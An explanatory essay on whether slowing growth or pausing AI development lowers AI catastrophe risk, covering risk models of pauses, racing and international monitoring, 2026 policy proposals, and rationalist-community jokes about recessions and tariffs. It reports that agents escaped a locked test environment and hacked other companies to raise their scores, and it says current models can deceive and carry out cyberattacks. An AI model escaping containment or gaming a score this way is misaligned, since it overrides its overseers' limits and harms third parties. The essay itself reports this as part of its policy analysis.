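Even if safety research continues through the slump, a pause of the same length leaves the risk ten points lower than the slump does. The pause adds all its time at the start, when the models are still fairly safe, whereas the slump lengthens the dangerous months at the end. For the same reason, a pause with the usual safety research does more harm than good if it starts after about month 16, because a dangerous model is already running and little hazard remains for new safety knowledge to prevent.

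A later pause could also be worth more, because stronger AI can make safety research more productive. According to Gan, a 2026 model by Nick Bostrom allows for this. Gan tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to begin a year-long pause moved to month 9.2, but this lowered the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

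### How far to trust these numbers

These percentages are all judgements, not measurements. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and others put the danger much lower. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%.

The assumed benefit of a year's safety research also comes from a judgement. The AI Futures Project thinks strict limits on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to produce that figure. The model shows what follows if a year of research is that useful, but provides no evidence that it is.

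Gan also assumes that safety knowledge depends on safety's *share* of computing power rather than the amount, so a laboratory that doubles all its computing power doesn't learn about safety any faster. This is close to Yudkowsky's premise that safety research advances at the same pace whatever its resources, while AI research speeds up with more of them. If that premise is wrong, the slump that raises the risk to 81% is the more realistic one.

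The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends, perhaps because an AI still under control can help control its successors. If the danger continued, finishing takeoff safely would be worth less.

Regulators face the same uncertainty about how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard rate below about 5% a month and to delay no milestone by more than a year, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all the laboratory's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

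Gan's solution is to spend the first year only on safety. By the end of that year, the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original research path with an eighth of the total instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

### Who pays for the delay?

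A slump hurts almost everyone, and one that reduced world output by 2% would cost more than $2.2 trillion a year. Even an AI slowdown that stopped all of Nvidia's sales, now running at about $460 billion a year, would directly cost only about a fifth as much.

The indirect cost could be larger if a sudden halt caused a financial crash. A limit announced well in advance would be less likely to cause one than an overnight ban.

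Within the AI industry, Gan's safety-first policy makes customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the model assumes, a version with seven and a half months of preparation reduces the loss to about 4%.

A company could instead give safety research more computing power without slowing AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers diverting computing power from customers and using most of it early, so that the resulting safety knowledge protects against more of the danger. In this scenario, customers give up 11.5% of their services during takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower.

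Taking the computing power from capability research also slows AI down. Whether customers lose less this way depends on how much they gain when takeoff ends and the research chips are freed. If they would then get less than about 64% of the laboratory's computing power, they lose less when capability research contributes too. Capability research is also the better source for customers if it already uses more than about 64% of the total. According to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to something other than paying customers, which puts it above that threshold.

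### Who has to agree?

A recession may delay AI by accident, and one advantage it has over a voluntary pledge is that nobody has to agree to it. But it is hardly a policy that anyone can adopt, because governments normally fight recessions and no politician could easily campaign for one.

Competition between companies makes it harder to slow AI on purpose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each gain from finishing first but count only their own share of the extra danger. They get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same research share for all three, in their joint interest, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. When only one laboratory follows the rule, the others slow down only partly.

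Making every company do more safety research is no substitute for slowing the race. In the model, if each laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety while still racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

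A national rule leaves foreign competitors free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a rival country is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival gradually loses that source, so it needs twelve months to catch up. Some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they let the rival catch up just when AI is most dangerous.

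The two countries could instead pause together and monitor each other. Both gain, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, the countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring only until month 18.9. Shared, verified safety research extends this to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

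A weak world economy might help here. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, cheating would remain slow for longer and the agreement could last longer. This suggests that a limit on new chips would strengthen a pause, but it does not make a slump a good policy.

### The proposals of 2026

Companies and their employees began calling for slower AI in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

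A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI said in a statement of support that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

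In September Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the AI of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises in them. He thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

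If Amodei is right, extra years would be much more useful now than in 2013, when Yudkowsky wished for twenty of them. Slow growth delays AI gradually, over decades, so much of the extra time would have come before researchers had anything useful to study. Yudkowsky could reply that he wanted the time for mathematical theory, which doesn't require dangerous models.

The political response was unenthusiastic. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and held the companies responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission. But Gan's racing model suggests that a company acting alone would achieve little, and an agreement between competitors might break competition law. Amodei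 acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, and limits on the pace of AI. One limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

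Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

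On these estimates, the waiting period would gain about as much time as a slump does in Gan's model, where the delay is four and a half months. But it would cost far less, and safety researchers could keep their budgets and study the new AI model while they waited.

Some critics think the plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and he wants the car to stop.

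On the other side, Sacks complained in October that a bill written by Anthropic would cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and so would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A year earlier he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation draws this charge.

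The charge is somewhat convincing against a fixed threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross it, and they are less able than Anthropic to pay for audits. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold regularly. The charge is less convincing against the waiting period, which would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and could help others catch up.

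Any such law also faces political obstacles. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for strict AI rules among members of the new Congress, but expects a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his company.

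### A delay of ten years

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he expects a delay that long to require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one, called Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict it. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

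Verification may be affordable. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Countries could also put new data centres where the other side could destroy them without starting a war. For instance, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

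Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's basic example. The countries would therefore need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on the growth of computing power. They would also need safeguards against abuse, because an agency that could search for secret data centres could use the same powers against political opponents.

Yudkowsky's institute favours a stricter approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the same two countries restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI can advance safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

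Neither plan calls for a poorer world. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid AI's risks to benefit from the growth it could bring.

### Chip export controls

Grace listed trade policy among the ways to reduce the computing power available for AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the 2025 tariffs, these controls apply specifically to AI hardware.

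The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead, so four years of controls have not left China far behind, though the gap might have been even smaller without them.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much export controls could help. In the model, a rival six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. If the controls explained the whole difference in computing power, they would give the United States up to 7.6 more months to pause safely. Smuggling and Chinese-made chips would reduce this.

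But export controls don't slow American companies, which may even find it easier to buy chips when China can't. If the first dangerous AI is likely to be American, the controls alone won't delay it. They make it safer for the United States to slow down, but it would still have to choose to do so. Amodei wants both the controls and a slowdown, along with safety talks with China. China may be less willing to talk if it sees the controls as an attempt to win the race.

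### The people who can't wait

Grace suspected that some people resisted slowing AI because they hoped it would arrive in time to save their own lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he takes the harm of delay seriously even though he favours some delay.

A simple calculation shows how large this loss could be. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everybody or end disease and ageing at once, and that the chance of the good outcome is 25%. On average, more of the people now alive would survive with a year's delay than without it if the delay raised that chance to just 25.2%. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research raises it to 60%.

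Long delays are harder to justify in this way, because roughly 15% of the people now alive will die within twenty years. If the chance of success were 25% without a delay, a twenty-year delay would have to raise it to more than 29% to make up for those deaths. If the chance were already above 85%, no improvement could make up for them.

The assumption that AI would end all disease at once exaggerates the harm of waiting. The calculation also leaves out the extra years people would enjoy before a catastrophe and the interests of future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a short delay. A targeted slowdown could let doctors and drug companies keep using existing AI, whereas a slump would cut funding for all medicine.

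## How does the AI safety community joke about slow growth and trade policy?

If slow growth makes AI safer, a badly handled recession or a trade war might help save the world. Most jokes about growth among people who worry about AI start from this idea. They take something nearly everyone considers a failure, show that it would be good news if Yudkowsky's argument were right, and leave readers to decide whether to be grateful for the failure or reject the argument.

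### Recessions as the reason we are alive

Yudkowsky made the first joke himself. He wrote that he had sometimes thought, "half-jokingly and half-anthropically", of looking for investments that would pay off if the whole rich world slowly became like Spain, where about a quarter of workers were then unemployed. He reasoned that most worlds in which people survive would be stagnant.

"Anthropic" reasoning accounts for the fact that people can only observe a world in which they are alive. Suppose there are 300 equally likely futures, and the economy stagnates in 100 and grows in 200. If people survive in 90% of the stagnant futures and 10% of the growing ones, 110 futures have survivors, and 90 of those are stagnant. A fair bet on stagnation would return $3 for every $1 staked if the economy stagnates and nothing if it grows, so on average it would break even. Averaged over only the futures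 with survivors, it would return about $2.45, because nobody survives in 180 of the 200 futures where the bet loses.

An annuity works similarly, since it pays its buyer only while the buyer lives. The half-joke therefore contains some sensible decision-making, but it is doubtful advice for someone with Yudkowsky's aims. If the economy grew fast and unfriendly AI arrived in 2035, he would have had 22 years to spend his money before then, and money for safety research is more useful in that world than in one that stagnation has already made safer.

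A commenter, Rolf Andreassen, suggested that the same reasoning might explain the recessions of the twenty-first century. He wrote that people who thought idiots ran the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, should consider what had happened in the worlds where it made better decisions. Those worlds might now consist of "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He found the theory especially compelling because Japan, which was famous for its robots, had just had two "lost decades" of growth, and the countries that were best at robots and AI would obviously need the most stagnation.

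Yudkowsky is a rather fitting target for this joke. Elsewhere in the discussion, he recommended the economist Scott Sumner and "market monetarism", whose supporters thought the Federal Reserve was creating too little money after the financial crisis. His own argument about AI implies that this mistake was fortunate because it slowed economic growth.

Others joined in. One said the theory also explained why the dot-com boom had to burst. Another added the failure of Charles Babbage to build his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, the killing of Archimedes, and the fact that people mostly use the internet for chatting, games and porn. Then a commenter called gjm wrote that it "unfortunately also explains" a further set of events:

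- Alan Turing never published his work on the theory of computation.
- Complex political reasons that nobody understood put an end to every general-purpose computer project of the 1950s.
- An earthquake killed everyone at the Dartmouth Conference, the 1956 meeting that gave AI its name.
- All attempts to make integrated circuits mysteriously failed.
- Moore's Law stopped in the early 1980s.
- Nobody ever built a computer that could beat a chess grandmaster.

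None of this happened. The list scored higher than any other comment in the discussion, and it contains a real argument. If AI had destroyed nearly every world in which computing went well, survivors should mostly find themselves in worlds where computing went badly.

A rough calculation shows how strongly this counts against Andreassen's theory. Suppose an early disaster stops computing in 1% of worlds, and AI has killed everyone by 2013 in all but one in ten thousand of the rest. Of a million worlds, 10,000 then survive without computers and only 99 with them. Worlds where someone could read gjm's comment on a laptop would make up about 1% of surviving worlds, compared with 99% if AI had destroyed nothing. The laptop is therefore evidence of about 100 to 1 against the idea that AI has been wiping out worlds on this scale.

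Andreassen replied that everything on the list was true in other possible worlds, which might be much more probable than ours. Perhaps most survivors owed their lives to a "Cuban War of 1963" that had returned the economy to steam and horses, and ours was a very unusual world that two recessions had barely saved. This reply defends the theory but makes it useless, because anthropic reasoning predicts what people will see only if they are fairly typical survivors. If they may be extremely untypical, it gives them no particular reason to expect a recession.

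An even simpler objection is that faster growth would not have advanced AI by much. If better decisions had made the economy 10% larger from 2008 onwards, and AI research had grown with it, researchers would have done an extra half a year's work by 2013. They would have had the AI of early 2014, which was not capable of turning people into computronium.

Paul Crowley, another commenter, explained why a long list of lucky escapes should make people suspicious. Someone who survives a shooting that killed most people in the same position should expect to find one reason for it. The gun may have jammed, or the hiding place may have been good, but probably not both. If each had an independent 1% chance of saving a person, only about one survivor in 200 would find that both had happened. So listing Babbage, Archimedes and the dot-com crash together does not make the case stronger. gjm agreed, but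 made an exception for someone who is shot at repeatedly, who should expect to find either many reasons or one very broad one, such as sabotaged guns. gjm thought the examples in the discussion needed an anthropic explanation about as much as gjm's being over 40 and not dead did.

One participant took the Babbage joke seriously and reached the opposite conclusion. If Babbage had built his machine, programming and work on friendly AI would have begun much earlier, when there was no powerful hardware for anyone to misuse. "Imagine if this conversation were taking place with 1970's technology," the commenter wrote. On this view, the nineteenth-century setback to computing was bad luck, which contradicts the theory that every such setback makes us safer.

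### Dumber politicians

Mitchell Porter answered Yudkowsky's question with five of his own. The first was "Do Earths with dumber politicians have a better chance at FAI?" He then asked the same about anti-intellectual cultures and about worlds with "less missionary rationalism", a dig at LessWrong's efforts to teach the public to think better. His last two questions were how much time people should spend pondering the first three, and how much they should spend pondering the fourth.

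This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an attempt to discredit a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Stupid governments and contempt for learning slow science down just as a weak economy does, so anyone who welcomes the economic slowdown ought to welcome them too. The argument doesn't work on Yudkowsky because he did not find that conclusion absurd.

"How much dumber?" he asked. He said "sure" to making politicians slightly dumber if it slowed growth, or preferably cut science funding and left growth alone, and if it caused no other stupid decisions that mattered to AI. He found it hard to think of any such decisions, because he already expected politicians to get almost all of them wrong. But he worried that this was a failure of his imagination, and that even dumber politicians could always make things worse in ways he hadn't thought of. He gave the same answer about anti-intellectual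 cultures. He said no only to the third question, because missionary rationalists were a tiny part of the world's population and did most of the work on friendly AI.

He made another distinction when a different commenter brought up raising human intelligence. Dumber *researchers* everywhere would not help friendly AI, he wrote, because smart people probably make more difference to safety work than to the unsafe kind. So his replies to Porter are more consistent than they look. In each case he was asking whether the misfortune would hurt safety research less than it hurt everything else. Porter's joke wrongly makes the argument sound like a general preference for stupidity, but it does show how selective the misfortune would have to be, since a country can't easily choose politicians who are foolish about growth but wise about AI.

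A less friendly commenter, D_Alex, wrote that the post "reeks of an ego trip" and summed it up as Yudkowsky telling the world to slow down because he wanted more time for his research. Other readers gave the comment a negative score, but it has some point, because the argument requires one small group's work to continue while the rest of the world slows down, and Yudkowsky belonged to that group.

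Yudkowsky also answered jokes that made no argument. When he wrote that everyone would die within hours if people suddenly had unlimited computing power, a commenter objected, with a winking face, that surely at least a few people would get a Fate Worse Than Death instead. Yudkowsky replied that he was quite confident they would not, because nobody would have time to build an AI close enough to human morality to go wrong in that way.

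### Changing the clock

LessWrong users post hoaxes on 1 April, some of them about ways to delay AI. Korzekwa (2023), in *A policy guaranteed to increase AI timelines*, noted that most people seem to think it safer for AI to arrive in 2060 than in 2030, but that no existing proposal could ensure the later date. He proposed that the authorities redefine the second from 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a caesium atom to 919,263,177, which would increase the number of years until powerful AI tenfold.

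AI Impacts published the piece, which is written like an ordinary policy paper. It cites the precedents that scientists once defined the second by the Earth's rotation and later by its orbit, and notes that the new definition would keep all the significant figures. It says AI companies might panic on seeing that their research now took ten times as many years, but probably couldn't speed up enough to compensate. Executives who learned that they would live for hundreds of years might even take long-term risks more seriously. Because new clocks and textbooks would be expensive, it suggests that the authorities could make the change in secret and let everyone keep using the old seconds.

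Korzekwa was mocking the habit of treating a later date for AI as an end in itself. If AI was seven years away in 2023, it would now be seventy "years" away, but nobody would have more time to work on safety. A neutral slowdown would also delay AI without getting more safety work done. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if thinking does not slow down along with the economy.

The comparison makes slow growth look slightly better than it is, because slow growth would allow more time for earthquakes and wars before AI arrived, while a new clock would not.

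### Destroying all technology

On the same day, Barnett (2023), in *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, proposed getting rid of everything, including "sharpened stones and hand axes". People would melt the cars, burn the tables and books, and forget how to make fire. A limit on calories would fall with each generation, in case natural selection kept making humans smarter. Inspectors would count the gazelles each tribe caught and, if a tribe caught too many, be willing to choke its members with their bare hands.

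Barnett's joke copies, almost sentence by sentence, an article that Yudkowsky had published in TIME three days earlier, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky wrote that this pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with governments tracking AI chip sales and willing to bomb an illegal data centre. Barnett treats that ban as the proposal that asks for too little. Where Yudkowsky had considered an exception for AI that worked only on biology, Barnett considers one for the germ theory of disease, but would drop it if it caused any complications.

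The parody raises the question of where such reasoning stops. If keeping any technology raises the chance that somebody eventually builds dangerous AI, and no such chance is acceptable, then every exception looks like a mistake. Similarly, someone who prefers 1% growth to 4% because it delays AI has to explain why a permanent return to hand axes wouldn't be better still. One good answer is that people without technology would face plagues and asteroids for ever. Another is that extremes like this are a poor way to argue, as Yudkowsky had already said in 2013. But both answers imply that there is a limit to how much delay is worth.

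Some readers joined in by trying to propose more extreme measures than Barnett had. The AI researcher known as TurnTrout objected that people would still be able to *imagine* technology, so an imaginary superintelligence could take over their minds. TekhneMakre found that too mild and called for a worldwide ban on pursuing goals, including going to the shop for milk. Doodling would remain legal, but an international alliance would tease anyone who became too purposeful until they stopped. Others suggested sterilising the planet, then destroying the universe, then preventing events in all other universes.

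Other readers took the proposal at face value. One, A_S_Mikael, pleaded with Barnett that regression would destroy mankind and that it would be better to teach people to use technology properly. Richard Kennaway then posted two very short stories. In one, the narrator gives up meat, then plants, then worries about the suffering of rocks, and finally sets out to return all of creation to the void. A_S_Mikael consoled him by saying that other creatures would eat him in turn. When another reader began to dispute the physics, Kennaway explained that the stories were fiction.

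A commenter cited Poe's law, which says that without a clear signal, nobody can reliably tell a parody of an extreme view from the real thing. The post was labeled "April Fool's" and "Humor", but the labels didn't make the joke clear to everyone. Another commenter, Natália, said that GPT-4 had written the parody, and reproduced a note from the model with a plea to readers not to mistake the essay's message for its own. It is hard to say whether the note was genuine or another joke.

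The misunderstandings hurt people who seriously want to slow AI. A long-time LessWrong reader who thought the danger was small listed "destroy all technology" and starting a third world war among the horrific remedies that people on the site sometimes advocated. The reader may not have had Barnett's post in mind, but an outsider who saw the post without its label could easily have made the same list.

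In one reply, Portia treated the parody as fair criticism. She found it extremely concerning when people who care about the distant future always accept certain damage to avoid a horrifying but uncertain scenario. She compared this to shooting your own child in case it grows up to kill you, and preferred measures whose immediate effects are also good, such as more money for safety research. Slow growth does badly by that standard because its harm is immediate and its benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

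Another reader, Craig Winston, argued in earnest that "the fact that we are breathing" proves that AI will not kill everyone, because otherwise some alien civilisation's AI would have reached us already. Andreassen had joked that we are alive because recessions keep saving us from an enormous danger. Neither inference is reliable, because anyone who can discuss the question must be alive. Someone also pointed out to Winston that there may be no other civilisations to send an AI.

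### Blaming the thumb

Zack M. Davis's "The Evolution of Humans Was Net-Negative for Human Values", posted on 1 April 2024, links to Yudkowsky's 2013 question and extends his argument several million years into the past. Some people think AI safety research has done more harm than good because it helped AI companies more than it helped safety. Davis asks when things first went wrong. Many would say in 2015, when people who were worried about AI founded OpenAI. But Turing had warned in 1951 that machines might take control, and the novelist George Eliot had raised the possibility in 1879, so perhaps the mistake was failing to start preparing then. Or perhaps the ancient Greeks were at fault for failing to discover evolution and breed more intelligent descendants.

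Davis finally settles on the opposable thumb. Humans may be about the stupidest creatures that could have built a technological civilisation, and they did so partly because their ancestors' hands, which evolved for climbing trees, were also good for making tools. Crows have no hands, and octopuses live under water, where they can't light a fire. A species like that would have needed to be much cleverer than humans to develop technology, so by the time it could build AI, it would also have been better at making AI safe.

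The conclusion is that humans should perhaps wish they had died out and left the job to the octopuses. This follows if an octopus utopia would be good enough by human standards. If humans have a 10% chance of making AI safe and the octopuses would have had a 50% chance, humans should prefer the octopuses as long as the future they built was at least a fifth as good, by human standards, as one that humans built. Davis suggests that the values of two evolved species might overlap far more with each other than with an AI's.

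The joke has the same structure as the 2013 argument. Yudkowsky objected to growth because it helps unfriendly AI more than it helps friendly AI, and Davis says the same of thumbs. The joke shows that almost anything that made people more capable could fail this test, however much they value it, but not that the test is wrong. A reader who objects to growth but not to thumbs can reply that nobody can do anything about thumbs, or that it is reasonable to care about humans in particular.

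LessWrong's *April Fool's* collection also includes "PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides", which Will Petillo posted on 1 April 2025. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, while e/acc (effective accelerationism) is a movement that wants AI as soon as possible. The swap makes some sense if accidents decide what the public thinks. A reckless industry might cause a disaster that turned voters against AI, as Chernobyl turned them against nuclear power, and more careful development might prevent that backlash.

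Such a plan needs a disaster large enough to frighten people but small enough for them to survive, and nobody can choose its size. Yudkowsky dismissed similar reasoning in 2013, when a commenter suggested that rapid change might make people more interested in stable AI. He called this "an extremely fragile and weak transmission mechanism", and said the same of most theories in which events lead people to a belief that eventually makes them agree with you about policy. A version of this objection applies to slow growth, because it too is supposed to improve AI policy indirectly.

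### Saved by the visa queue

In L Rudolf L's short story *Survival without dignity* (2024), a man wakes up in a hospital in 2045 after 21 years and is surprised that there are still humans. A visitor called Anthony explains that civilisation survived without anyone doing anything wise, because one piece of red tape after another happened to get in the way of the AIs.

The title reverses a phrase of Yudkowsky's, because in the story humanity survives but loses its dignity. On April Fools' Day in 2022, he announced that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* explains that this meant replacing the goal that humanity survives the century with the goal of improving the log-odds that it does. By this measure, raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 is worth about as much as raising the odds from even to two to one,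 so people who think they will probably lose still have something to work for. One reader replied that trying to die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds. The date left it unclear how far Yudkowsky was joking, but later events showed that his pessimism was real.

Much of the rescue comes from trade and labour policy. American companies build their largest data centre in the United Arab Emirates because nobody can get permission to build a big enough power supply in the United States. The AIs are legal persons by the time they start to take American jobs in 2027, so the government treats them as immigrants. They have to queue for H-1B visas, which the United States gives to skilled foreign workers and limits to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for those with a master's degree. An AI that does the work of several people needs several visas. Anthony calls this "a de-facto ban on AIs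 leading to economic growth or productivity gains".

This world avoids disaster partly through protectionism, though nobody planned it that way. The narrator asks whether AIs working on alignment were at least exempt, but they were not, because no politician could put big AI companies ahead of family shops that needed an AI accountant. The restriction also slows safety research, so L Rudolf L has to add another accident to make up for it. AI companions become so good at keeping their users that no company can win customers from another, and the laboratories lose their reason to race.

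Later a solar storm wrecks the power grid, and the government lifts trade barriers to import what it needs to rebuild. Industry booms, and within three years several powers have military nanotechnology. A rogue superintelligence then starts taking the planets apart for material. It has been trained to obey Californian law, so the government pays for billionaires' holiday homes all over the solar system. The machine gives up because dismantling a planet would spoil the residents' view. Anthony remembers only at the end to mention one harm of the delay, a pandemic that killed 1.3 billion people.

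Several readers thought the story was about anthropic survival because it had too many convenient coincidences to be about anything else. L Rudolf L hadn't intended this but found it reasonable. This reading also fits gjm's exception to Crowley's rule. Anthony's world faces repeated threats to its survival, so a survivor in 2045 should expect to look back on a series of absurd escapes, however likely survival was at the start.

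Some readers replied to the story in earnest. One expected something like it to be closer to what actually happens than either sudden extinction or a complete solution to alignment. Another objected that nanobots in the upper atmosphere couldn't aim sunlight well enough to destroy things on the ground, and L Rudolf L, who had worried that nobody would check, replied with a page of optics. The same critic asked why nobody elsewhere in the world built an AI that ignored Californian law. L Rudolf L admitted that this was a hole in the plot, and many real plans for slowing AI in one country have the same problem.

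### Tariffs as safety policy

The tariffs of 2 April 2025 came the day after April Fools' Day. Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that they would cripple American AI in particular. A LessWrong reader quoted the sentence and asked, "Are we in a survival-without-dignity timeline after all?", adding, "Big if true."

To an economist, a tariff is the standard example of a policy that sounds helpful but makes a country poorer. It raises prices for buyers and moves workers into industries where they produce less, and economists who disagree about most other things tend to agree that broad tariffs are a mistake. The joke depends on this, because tariffs that made America richer would bring dangerous AI closer. On Yudkowsky's argument, tariffs could be good because they slow growth, and the policy's author would have helped to save humanity by accident. The same thing happens in L Rudolf L's story,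 so readers who knew it needed no explanation.

The commenter's second joke was that perhaps "we keep living in Nerd Hell" and the tariffs mysteriously fail to hurt AI, leaving people poorer without making AI any safer. This was a better forecast than the first joke, since the government soon exempted the machines that AI companies needed most.

There is little sign of an older tradition of jokes about trade. The comedians of 2013 made fun of central bankers, politicians and recessions, but none of their best-known jokes was about trade. LessWrong's collection of April Fools' posts up to 2025 has more than fifty titles, none about tariffs or free trade. The idea that tariffs are an accidental AI safety policy seems to have appeared only after actual tariffs were imposed, and even then mostly as a passing remark.

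Mowshowitz himself made a different joke about the same events. The tariff rates came from a crude formula based on each country's trade balance with the United States, and people soon noticed that chatbots suggested much the same formula when asked for an easy way to set tariffs. He pointed out that if officials had got it from a chatbot, those who complained that AI had no effect on the economy could now say the effect was hugely negative. He thought officials probably hadn't done this. If they had, bad economic advice from AI would have led to a slump that slowed AI down.

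People who want AI sooner share the tariff joke's premise that free trade speeds up AI, but they see this as a reason to oppose tariffs. For example, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, urged the United States in *AI, not Tariffs, is the Future of U.S. Economic Dominance* to drop the tariffs, deregulate AI, and pursue general AI faster than anyone else.

Mowshowitz worries about AI at least as much as the joker does, but the tariffs appalled him. *AI #111: Giving Us Pause*, an issue of his newsletter from later that month, warned that they would push America's allies toward its rivals and raise costs for its companies. The subtitle referred to a 90-day suspension of some of the tariffs, though readers who had spent two years arguing about pausing AI may have heard a pun. A country that has just started a trade war with everyone is badly placed to negotiate an international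 agreement on AI. For anyone who thinks such an agreement is the best hope, delaying AI by a few months would not make up for making it harder to reach.

Still, some people hold the joke's view seriously. In another LessWrong discussion, about measures that hold back American AI companies, one user was not persuaded by the argument that these companies should stay ahead because they take safety more seriously. The user would rather have three more years before general AI, but added in a footnote that this referred only to the effect on AI, since such measures could obviously be part of policies that were terrible for the world overall, "like tariffs or restricting immigration".

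The joke leaves out the footnote. In 2013 Yudkowsky warned defenders of growth against picking out one good effect and forgetting the lost time. Anyone who cheered for the tariffs because they might delay AI would make the opposite mistake, counting the time gained but forgetting the loss of allies, incomes and safety budgets.
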